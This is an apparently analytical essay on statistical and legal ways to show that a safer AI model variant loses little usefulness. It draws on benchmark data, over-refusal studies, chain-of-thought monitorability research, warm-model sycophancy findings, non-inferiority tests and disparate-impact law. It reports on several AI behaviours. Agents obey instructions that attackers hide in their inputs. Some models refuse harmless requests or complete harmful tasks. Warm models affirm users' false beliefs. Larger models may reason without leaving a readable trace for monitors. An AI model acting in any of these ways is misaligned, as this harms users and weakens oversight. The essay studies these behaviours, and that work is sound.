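| Model | GPQA | Telling safe from unsafe records (R-Judge) | Ignoring planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Not completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
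|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.0% | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3% | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 49.1% | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

InjecAgent hides an attacker's instructions in material that the model reads. GPT-4.1-nano resists these instructions about three times as often as Llama-3.3-70B, but it carries out harmful tasks almost as often. GPT-4.1-nano would therefore be useful evidence of a feasible alternative for someone whose AI agent obeyed an attacker's hidden message, but nearly useless for someone harmed by a user's own request. The safety test has to measure the kind of failure that caused the injury, just as the capability test has to measure what the product is used for. These figures come from one run per model, and a science exam only roughly indicates how well a model works as an agent.

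A frontier can also use over-refusal as its measure of lost usefulness. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models this way. These are five of their results on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests which sound dangerous:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
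| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B beats Llama-3-8B on both measures, which suggests that most of Llama's refusals did not make it safer. The models are close in size, so running cost probably doesn't explain the difference. The gap in unsafe answers is too small to rely on, because the two models that graded the answers often disagreed about what was harmful. They agreed well about refusals, where the gap is more than ten points. But the models are not fully matched on capability, because the usefulness score measures only whether a model answers harmless requests, not how well. Qwen-2.5-7B also came out about five months after Meta released Llama-3-8B in April 2024, so a claimant could not cite it as a product already on the market when Llama was released.

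Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and unsafe answers across all 21 models. This weakens a developer's claim that fewer needless refusals would have meant more harm. Desai and colleagues, however, found that models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to over-refuse more. The two studies used different models and prompts, and they probably also differ in what counts as success. Al Hasan and Biswas count any harmless reply to a harmful prompt as safe, so a model can do well without refusing. A developer can therefore avoid part of the trade-off by training the model to answer risky questions carefully.

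A trade-off can appear in a small group of models even when none exists. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, those that completed fewer harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

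An empty region on the chart is also only weak evidence that no developer could build a model there. In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a test about national security and public safety, no model had both a harmful-compliance score below 15% and an over-refusal rate below 2%. This result covers only the models tested, and their developers may have been able to build better ones.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

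OpenAI has used a capability-matched comparison to study a safety property that ordinary tests do not cover. A second model, called the monitor, can read a reasoning model's chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), call a model *monitorable* to the extent that a monitor can predict such behaviour. In the simplest case they score it as

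monitorability = (share of bad behaviour flagged) × (share of good behaviour cleared).

A monitor scores 0.72 if it flags 80% of the bad behaviour and clears 90% of the good behaviour. Random guessing scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0. More common measures give a monitor that flags everything a score above 0. For example, the usual score on R-Judge doesn't count correctly cleared cases. Wang and colleagues calculated that answering "unsafe" every time would earn 0.69 on it, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

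The OpenAI team trained a family of models with pretraining compute that varied by a factor of about 100, and gave them the same further training in mathematics, science and coding. They ran each model at many effort settings, measured its average success on three hard tests, and compared monitorability at equal success rates. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it may work out more of the answer without writing it down.

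The *monitorability tax* is what a developer gives up by making this switch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the results, uses the term in two senses. At equal capability, the tax is the extra computing that the smaller model needs. But the developer could have used that computing to let the larger model reason for longer, which would have made it more capable. At equal running cost, then, the tax is the capability that the developer forgoes. OpenAI calls this loss small but gives no figure for it in the text, and it reports the extra computing only as multipliers for some examples on a chart. Anyone who wants to use the tax in a feasibility argument will have to measure it on the models in dispute.

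The switch is otherwise a promising alternative. Developers that sell models in several sizes already have the smaller one, and they can change the effort setting without retraining anything. But OpenAI did not count the time users wait for a longer chain of thought. It also trained each model only once, so the medium-sized model's departure from the trend may be due to chance. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the two models might not be equally capable on unfamiliar work. A readable chain of thought also prevents an injury only if a monitor checks it in time and something then stops the reply.

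Two models of equal capability can differ in monitorability because of their training data. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small reasoning models on different mixtures of tasks. Capability and monitorability rose together on some tests and moved in opposite directions on others. Training that allowed longer chains of thought improved performance but may have reduced the gain in monitorability. These findings are consistent with OpenAI's result, which came from changing the effort setting of finished models. Adding a final stage of instruction-following training raised the best monitorability score from 0.54 to 0.64 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.57 in the other, although these versions also trained for longer. A developer might therefore get more readable reasoning without switching to a smaller model.

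### Warm and cold versions of the same model

An experiment on friendly chatbots comes closer to the behaviour at issue in lawsuits over emotional harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher fine-tuned each of five finished models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, to sound warmer. They trained the models on 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations, after instructing GPT-4o to rewrite each reply in a warmer style while keeping its meaning and facts.

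The warm models scored about as well as the originals on two tests of general ability, MMLU and the mathematical word problems of GSM8K, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. A developer who relied on these tests to evaluate a warm chatbot would have seen almost no change.

But the warm models made more mistakes in open conversation. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user's message expressed sadness. When the user stated a wrong belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages, so the averages are the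 safer figures to cite.

Each warm model shares its pretraining, its size and nearly all of its fine-tuning with the original, so these pairs match in more ways than most. However, the warm models' replies were 16% shorter, and longer replies tended to contain fewer errors. Controlling for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7.0 points.

The fine-tuning itself might also have caused the errors, whatever its style. To check, the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Depending on the model and the condition, the cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. A caption in the journal version calls these changes "minimal", which is inaccurate because a fall of 13 points is larger than the average effect of warmth. The caption to the same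 chart in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), gives "−3 pp to +13 pp changes to error rates", which reads as if the cold models' error rates rose by up to 13 points. The text of both versions gives the direction correctly.

The cold models do show that fine-tuning on these conversations need not cause a large rise in errors. They are less useful for measuring how much harm warmth does, because cold fine-tuning sometimes improved accuracy, perhaps by teaching the models to be direct. Comparing warm models with cold ones therefore adds any benefit of coldness to the harm of warmth, and would make a warm chatbot look worse than comparing it with the original model does. Fine-tuning on the same replies without rewriting them would have been a cleaner control. For GPT-4o, the team also had to use a lower learning rate (how strongly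 each example changes the model) for the cold version than for the warm one. The other two models in this check used identical settings for warm and cold training.

### Whether warmth is a benefit

If a company had released one of these warm models, a claimant could propose the original model as the safer alternative. The original already existed, cost nothing more to develop, and was about as good at mathematics and general knowledge. The developer would answer that it was selling warmth and that the original was less warm.

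The study cannot settle this, because it measured how warm the replies sounded and how often they were wrong, but not whether they helped anyone. In its summary of the study, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) says that companies make chatbots warm to comfort users better, but also calls the change "cosmetic". If it is cosmetic, users of the original model lose nothing that matters. But a kind reply can really help someone who is grieving, and kindness may be the main reason people use a companion app. These users are also more exposed to the added errors, since the gap in errors between the warm and original models was widest when users said they were sad.

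A fair comparison for such a product would treat comfort as one of the useful tasks and match the models on it. Researchers could have people talk to each version for several weeks, then measure their loneliness or distress and ask which version they liked. If the original comforted people as well as the warm version did, the developer's answer would fail. If it comforted them less, the claimant would need a variant that is both warm and accurate. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether one can be built, and suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

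The team could answer part of this question with its existing models. It saved each model at several stages of warmth training, but compared errors only between the original and the version trained on the data twice. Plotting warmth against errors at every stage would show whether a slightly less warm model avoids most of the mistakes. Telling models to be warm through a system prompt, without fine-tuning, had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy, so the loss of accuracy depends at least partly on how a developer adds the warmth.

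## How much data it takes to show that nothing was lost

Claims that a safer variant is as useful as the baseline usually rest on two similar test scores. The scores may be similar because the safety measure did not reduce usefulness, or because the test was too small to detect the loss. Suppose the baseline answers 160 of 200 questions correctly (80%) and the variant answers 152 of another 200 (76%). The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a gain of about 4 points to a loss of about 12. Because this range includes zero, a researcher would report "no significant difference", but the variant could still be about 12 points worse.

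A less sensitive test is more likely to find no significant loss. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a review of medical trials, notes that cutting the number of participants makes an insignificant result more likely without making the treatments more equal. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, found a similar problem in studies of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to reduce the resources it needs to run. A report of a "small" loss can mean that the loss is small or that the test could not detect a small one. In their own 16 comparisons, with 500 questions each, the largest loss was 3.2 points. They calculated that a test of that size could reliably detect only losses of about 4 points or more, if the two versions disagreed on 10% of the questions.

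### The non-inferiority test

Drug researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a new treatment with fewer side effects works about as well as the old one. They use a *non-inferiority test*, which *A Bayesian framework to evaluate non-inferiority in randomized controlled trials* describes as a way to show no important loss of effect. They first set a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of benefit that they would not consider meaningful. After the trial, they check whether the whole confidence interval for the loss lies inside the margin. Europe's drug regulator, the EMA, recommends writing the margin into the trial's plan and using a 95% interval. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) gives US drug makers guidance on when to use such trials.

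The same test works for AI models. A variant passes if

*L* + 1.96 × *SE* < Δ

where *L* is the baseline's score minus the variant's, *SE* is the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in *L*), and Δ is the margin. Only the upper end of the interval matters, because an improvement is no objection to the variant. A variant whose true loss equals the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing, so statisticians call this a one-sided 2.5% test.

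An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing was lost until the data show otherwise, while a non-inferiority test assumes an unacceptable loss until the data rule it out. A small study may neither find a significant loss nor rule out a large one, so a claimant can truthfully cite the first result and the developer the second. The choice of test therefore works rather like a burden of proof. In a very large study, a loss can be statistically significant and still acceptable. If the confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.3 to 0.7 points, the variant is a little worse but still passes a non-inferiority test with a margin of one point.

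### How many questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the size of a test. Adapted to non-inferiority, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / Δ²

where *V* measures how much the difference between the models varies from question to question. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that a variant that has lost nothing passes 80% of the time.

If each model answers its own random sample of questions, *V* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) for the two models, where *p* is each model's share of correct answers. When both score 80%, *V* is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Ruling out a loss of one percentage point then takes 7.85 × 0.32 / 0.01², or about 25,000 questions per model.

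Fewer questions are needed if both models answer the same ones, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores together. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that only the questions exactly one model gets right affect the comparison. *V* is then roughly the share of such questions. If that share is 6%, about 4,700 questions are enough.

| Margin | Separate questions for each model | Same questions, 6% disagreement |
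|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 25,000 | 4,700 |
| 2 points | 6,300 | 1,200 |
| 3 points | 2,800 | 520 |
| 5 points | 1,000 | 190 |

Suppose a baseline model and a variant answer the same 5,000 questions and disagree on 300 of them. Only the baseline is right on 160, and only the variant is right on 140. The variant's net loss is 20 questions, or 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.35, so the 95% interval runs from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.1. If the largest acceptable loss is one point, the variant narrowly fails because the interval extends past that margin, but it would easily pass with a margin of two points.

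Testing both models on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, but by how much depends on how alike the models are. Light fine-tuning may leave most answers unchanged, but two models pretrained separately might disagree on 30% of the questions. Testing to a one-point margin would then take about 23,500 questions, nearly as many as with separate samples. To calculate the disagreement rate, an evaluator needs each model's answer to each question. Zhuang and colleagues had not kept these answers, so they had to assume a rate.

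These numbers are also optimistic because they are calculated for a variant that loses nothing. If it loses half a point, only half of a one-point margin remains, and the number of shared questions needed quadruples to about 19,000. A variant is also less likely to pass if several abilities are tested separately and it must pass every test. If it has lost nothing and has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it passes all ten only 11% of the time. Restoring the overall chance to 80% takes about twice as many questions per test.

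Related questions carry less information than independent ones. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error of a model's score tripled, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual correction is too small when the questions come from only a few sources.

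Specialist fields such as virology may not have thousands of good questions. In that case, an evaluator can ask each question several times to average out the randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each ten times instead of once reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Asking more often would never bring it below about 6.6, because repetition doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

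Some AI researchers already use non-inferiority tests. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested a compressed format for coding models on 542 tasks with a margin of 3 points. The format passed clearly at one model size and narrowly failed at two others, with adjusted *p*-values of 0.051 against a limit of 0.05. Drug regulators usually use a stricter limit of 0.025.

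Most papers on AI benchmarks report much less. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences up to 2024 that introduced benchmarks, and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Only 17.1% chose any of their questions by random sampling, although the formulas above treat the questions as a random sample of everything an evaluator could have asked. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. A narrow interval on an unrepresentative test may therefore be a poor measure of what users would lose.

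### Picking the best of many variants

A safety team rarely builds only one variant. Suppose it trains 20 that are equally good, tests each on 1,000 separate questions, and reports the one with the highest score. If every variant's true score is 80%, each measured score has a standard error of 1.26 points. The largest of 20 chance errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the winner looks about

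1.87 × 1.26 ≈ 2.4 points

better than it is. That is enough to hide a real loss of two points. If all the variants answer the same questions and each pair disagrees on 6%, the winner still looks about one point too good.

Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the top scores on 14 public benchmarks were between 0.09 and 3.86 points too high. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the two leaders scored 79.2%, or 78.3% after adjustment. The record on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than the adjustment.

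The baseline can benefit from the same kind of luck, because developers also choose among candidates before a release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on one public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If a developer chose the baseline by its score on a benchmark, that score is probably too high, and a variant not chosen that way will look worse in comparison than it should.

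The solution is to test both models on new questions that weren't used to choose either of them, because a variant's luck on the earlier questions doesn't carry over to new ones. The new set must be large enough for a non-inferiority test, and it can be used only once. If the variant fails and the team tries its second choice on the same questions, it is again using the test questions to choose a model.

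If new questions are scarce, the team can split the old ones, choose the best variant on one half and score it on the other. Xu and colleagues did this on their benchmarks and found that the winning scores were off by 2.38 points on average. A statistical correction reduced the error to 0.73 points, but it requires the results of every variant.

### What more questions cannot fix

If a claimant proposes a version that the developer had already saved, testing that version is enough. If the claimant says instead that a different training recipe would have produced an equally useful model, the result also depends on the luck of the training run. With *r* runs of each recipe, each tested on *n* questions, the standard error of the difference is roughly

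*SE* = √(2σ²/*r* + *V*/*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation of the score between runs of the same recipe. More questions shrink only the second term. If σ is 1 point and the researchers train each model once, the confidence interval extends at least 2.8 points on either side of the estimate, however long the test.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, built several datasets to improve a model's reasoning in Greek. They then fine-tuned one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect they had attributed to their data or methods. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each recipe. With the same variation, ruling out a one-point loss would take about 300.

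Other recipes vary much less between runs. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a group of tests. With so little variation, one or two runs of each recipe could exclude a one-point loss if the tests had enough questions. But three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, and on a separate grammar test the same models differed by 1.6 points.

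Safety scores vary between runs too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same safety recipe differed by up to 8 points in over-refusal on one test. If researchers train each model only once and a safety measure appears to raise over-refusal by 5 points, chance could easily be the reason.

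Even so, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) relies mostly on single models, explaining that extra test conversations take little compute compared with retraining. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a way to estimate the noise with less compute, using how much the score varies among the last few versions saved during one run. This method could miss a run that went wrong early, as the Greek model's second run may have done.

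A safer design can still be feasible when results vary between training runs, because a developer can train several models, discard the failures and confirm the best one's results on new questions. The extra runs count towards the cost of the safer design.

The grader is another source of error. Many evaluations use an AI model to judge the answers, and using a different judge or rewording its instructions can change the score. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications, one of them about safety, because they ignored this variation. Adding questions makes the problem worse, since the confidence interval narrows around a score that may be wrong.

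Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing two samples of answers from the same model before comparing two different models. The difference should be close to zero, and whatever remains shows how much noise the method produces. This check does not reveal a judge's consistent bias, which cancels out in the later comparison only if it affects both models equally.

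### Harms too rare to appear in the test

A severe harm might occur once in 10,000 relevant conversations, so a typical safety test will probably miss it. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper 95% confidence limit of roughly 3/*n* on the harm rate when no harm is seen, a result known as the *rule of three*.

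*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to public safety tests. A model that gave no harmful answers to 520 prompts could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.57%, and one that gave none to 2,100 prompts could have a rate of 0.14%. At 0.14%, a million relevant conversations would produce 1,400 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million trials with no harmful answers.

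The rule also assumes that the grader detects every harmful answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug harms, advises asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from zero events. If the grader misses half the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

If neither model fails during the test, the result provides no evidence that the variant is safer. But a few failures can be enough if they are one-sided. Suppose the two models are tested on separate, equally large samples of conversations, and the baseline fails eight times while the variant never fails. If the variant only halved the failure rate, each failure would have a two-thirds chance of coming from the baseline, and all eight would come from it only 4% of the time. This is good evidence that the variant cuts the rate by more than half, the threshold that matters for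 proving causation. However, if the baseline fails once per 10,000 conversations, collecting eight failures takes about 80,000 conversations with it.

Evaluators can collect failures faster by using prompts they expect to cause failures. They then have to assume that the variant reduces failures by the same proportion in ordinary use as on those prompts.

### Who should set the margin

In medicine, *Superiority and non-inferiority* argues that the margin should be the smallest difference that matters clinically, and that researchers can find it by asking expert clinicians and patients. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cautions that these people may disagree widely. In *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials*, the margins researchers chose, when expressed as a difference in percentages, ranged from 0.5 to 37 points, with a median of 8.

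AI researchers tend to choose smaller margins, but they do not choose them by asking users. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) uses 2 points on the MMLU exam as an example of a difference that does not matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also uses 2 points, and openly bases the figure on the differences its test can detect rather than on how much a loss would matter. That is reasonable for comparing research methods, but in a dispute over an injury it would make the acceptable loss depend on how many test questions somebody could afford to run.

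Neither party to a lawsuit should set the margin alone, because a wide margin helps the claimant and a narrow one helps the developer. People who use the product for a given task, or experts in that task, can better judge what loss they would notice. They should set the margin before anyone sees the results. Each important use should have its own margin, because a pharmacist might notice two extra mistakes in 100 answers that a student might not.

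Drug trials also suggest an upper limit on the margin. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should be smaller than the standard treatment's proven advantage over a placebo, since otherwise a useless drug could pass. If a chatbot's main selling point is a 3-point improvement over the previous version, a 4-point margin would allow the safer variant to lose all of it. Losses within the margin can also add up, since five safety measures that each lose just under one point can together lose nearly five.

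A larger safety gain may justify a larger loss. If a variant loses 4 points but prevents many deaths, the honest argument is that the loss is worth accepting. Widening the margin to 5 points to say that nothing was lost would hide the trade-off that the court has to judge.

### Scientific proof and the balance of probabilities

The non-inferiority test described above has a 2.5% chance of accepting a variant whose loss equals the margin and a 20% chance of rejecting one with no loss. It protects much more strongly against false reassurance than against missing a good alternative. This suits a drug regulator, which can ask for another trial before millions of people take the drug, and a researcher, who can leave a question open. A civil court has to decide for one side on the evidence it has, and it generally treats a wrong verdict against either side as equally bad. It therefore asks only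 whether a fact is more likely than not.

The difference matters for the variant that lost 0.4 points on 5,000 questions. It failed the one-point test because its interval reached 1.1 points. But if every size of loss seemed equally plausible before the test, the probability that the true loss is below one point is about 96%. A jury could therefore reasonably find that the variant probably lost less than a point, even though a scientist following the plan would report that the test had not shown the variant to be non-inferior.

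A 5% significance level cannot always be converted directly into a probability, because the probability also depends on what was plausible before the test. If every earlier attempt at the same safety measure had lowered performance by 5 points, one small study showing no loss would deserve less trust.

The lower standard of proof allows for chance but does not correct a biased comparison. An expert who reports the best of 20 variants without a fresh test probably gives too favourable an estimate, and a jury that relies on it may wrongly conclude that the variant probably lost less than a point.

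## What outsiders can prove without the developer's resources

A statistical comparison requires two models, and an injured person rarely has the data, computing power or weights to build the second. American discrimination law has dealt with a similar problem for half a century. A rejected job applicant may have to show that a fairer hiring test would have served the employer just as well, even though the employer chose the original test and holds the data.

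### The less discriminatory alternative

US law prohibits some practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*, and a case has three steps. First, the claimant shows the unequal effect, such as a lower approval rate for Black applicants. The defendant then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by identifying a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that serves the same need with less unequal effect. This is similar to a reasonable alternative design in product liability law, except that it reduces an unequal effect instead of a physical danger.

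Courts and agencies disagree about how well the alternative has to work. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024), some courts require it to be "equally effective", while the federal employment agency has suggested "comparably effective". The housing department rejected "equally effective", partly because many housing practices are hard to quantify. The same reasoning applies to chatbots, because a credit model has one main job at which two models can be equally good, but no single score measures how well a chatbot both drafts letters and explains blood tests.

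Cost matters too, but it is not decisive. Courts have rejected very expensive alternatives and accepted some that added administrative work. When the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) acted against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, it named alternative policies that would have cost lenders some interest revenue.

Regulators have recently narrowed the doctrine's reach in lending. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes a CFPB rule, effective 21 July 2026, stating that the main federal credit law does not cover disparate impact. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that mortgage claims under the Fair Housing Act survive, as do claims under state laws. Baker Donelson's *Disparate Impact Liability Is Top of Mind* reports that the housing department has proposed removing its own disparate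 impact regulation. The long experience with evidence under the doctrine is useful here whatever happens to those rules.

### Who should have to search

The Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Several lower courts then required employers to prove that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described showing an alternative as the claimant's task, and on 5 June 1989 it made that task harder. Congress responded in 1991 by telling courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before the 1989 decision, but that law was also unclear. Claimants now usually carry the burden, though Black and colleagues cite a 2006 appeals decision that still treated alternatives as part of the employer's case.

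Black and colleagues want companies to search for less discriminatory models before they deploy one. They rely on *model multiplicity*, the finding that many models can predict equally well overall while making different mistakes about different people. Some of those models will treat groups more equally than others. Developers already compare many candidates for accuracy, so also comparing them for unequal effects adds little work. Under the proposal, a company would have to justify its definition of good performance, record its search and explain why it stopped. A claimant could still point to an alternative that the company had missed.

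An outsider with access to a company's data can search for a less harmful version of its model. In December 2020 the lending company Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, examine its credit model. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants. It then tried different combinations of input variables and training settings, and identified a model that would probably have reduced the gap at an acceptable loss of accuracy. But Upstart had replaced the original model before the firm finished its analysis. Claimants against chatbot developers face the same difficulty, since the model they analyze may be replaced before they finish.

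Relman Colfax and Upstart never agreed on how to decide whether a loss in performance was acceptable. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the firm estimated the range within which the baseline model's own performance might fall, and accepted any alternative inside that range. Upstart measured the difference between the two models directly. If the baseline scored 80, with a range of 79 to 81, the firm would accept an alternative that scored 79.3. But if tests on the same applicants put the loss at 0.7 points, give or take 0.2, Upstart would say the alternative was clearly worse.

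Upstart's method measures the loss better, but it does not show whether 0.7 points matters. Relman Colfax's method sets a margin, but bases it on uncertainty about the baseline. If that uncertainty is mostly sampling error, a company could shrink the margin by testing on more applicants. Relman Colfax also describes a better basis for a margin, the company's own conduct. Some lenders keep using a model until its performance has dropped by a set amount, such as 5%, so they can hardly call a smaller drop unacceptable when it makes lending fairer. Similarly, if an AI developer has released a compressed model that scores 2 points lower to cut running costs, a claimant can ask why the same loss is too much to accept for safety.

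The search also gives reason to be less optimistic about multiplicity than Black and colleagues, who say that an equally accurate, less discriminatory model almost always exists. In Relman Colfax's experience, alternatives often score worse on the company's chosen measure because the company built the baseline to do well on that measure. The alternative to Upstart's model was practically indistinguishable from it at predicting who would default, but scored worse when the measure also included who would repay early.

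### Why good numbers on past data are not enough

If the law defined an alternative only by its accuracy and fairness scores, claimants could almost always produce one. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves this with a deliberately absurd example. A lender's old records show which customers repaid. For people who applied after the model's launch, the court can see whom the lender approved but not whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so it has to measure accuracy on the old records and fairness on the new ones. As long as no two applicants are identical, a rule could approve only those who repaid in the old records and everyone in the new ones. That rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and perfectly equal on the new ones, but no lender could use it.

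The chatbot equivalent is a filter that blocks only the exact messages quoted in the complaint. It would have stopped that conversation without lowering any benchmark score, but it would protect nobody else. A court would easily spot this flaw, but would find it harder to judge a filter that a claimant's expert had gradually tuned on conversations like the one in the case.

Laufer and colleagues propose that an alternative must be *reasonably projected* to be at least as accurate and significantly less discriminatory for people outside the data used to find it. Developers normally make such projections with data they set aside during training. In court, the claimant may have used all the available data to find the alternative, leaving none to test it on. If both models are of the same kind, their scores on representative data are a reasonable basis for the projection. A complex model that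 beats a simple one may only have memorised more of the data, so the court has to judge whether its advantage would hold for new people. This problem is easier to solve for chatbots, because evaluators can write new test conversations after the claimant has committed to a variant.

Hindsight creates a separate difficulty. Suppose a company has two models that look equally accurate and fair before launch, and it picks one arbitrarily. Data from later applicants then shows that the other would have been fairer. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should use only the data available before launch to decide whether the company did wrong, but should also use the later data to decide which model the company should use from now on. A claimant seeking damages over a chatbot should therefore show that tests possible before release would have shown the safer variant to be the better choice.

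### What a search can and cannot find

A company might defend itself by saying that accuracy and equality conflict. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is mathematically true. They score a model by its *utility*, the share of good applicants it accepts minus λ times the share of bad applicants it accepts, where λ sets how much bad acceptances matter. A model that selects both groups at the same rate, with no loss of utility, is possible whenever the current model's utility is at most

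*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of good and bad applicants, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group, with *b*₁ the larger. If 1,000 loan applicants are split into two equal groups, 60% of one group and 40% of the other would repay, and λ is 1, then *U*\* is 0.80. A lender that approves 90% of those who would repay and 10% of those who would not scores exactly 0.80, so a lender with a less accurate model than this cannot claim that treating the groups unequally is mathematically unavoidable.

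This calculation assumes that someone can know in advance who will repay. It refutes the argument that no fairer model could exist but does not show that anyone could build one, so a claimant still needs evidence about real training methods.

The difficulty of finding the best alternative does not excuse a company for ignoring one that is much better than the baseline. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer model of equal utility exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. But they also show that a company with full knowledge of its applicants could efficiently find a model as close to the fairest as it liked.

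To see what a search with few resources finds in practice, the team trained thousands of simple models on public income data, changing only the random seed or the training sample. It repeatedly drew 100 of these models, picked the one whose selection rates differed least between groups in one set of people, and tested it on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

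| Model and what changed | Gap in selection rates | Utility, out of 100 | How often the choice also had the smallest gap on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, training sample | −4.5 points | −1.1 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, training sample | −1.7 points | −1.9 | 64% |
| Random forest, training sample | −1.0 point | +1.2 | 37% |
| Random forest, random seed | −0.6 points | +1.3 | 30% |

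All four gaps shrank by a statistically significant amount, and utility also rose for the random forests. None of the searches produced a clear improvement on a much smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the gap was already small. An advantage found on past data can therefore carry over to new people, but a claimant cannot assume that it will.

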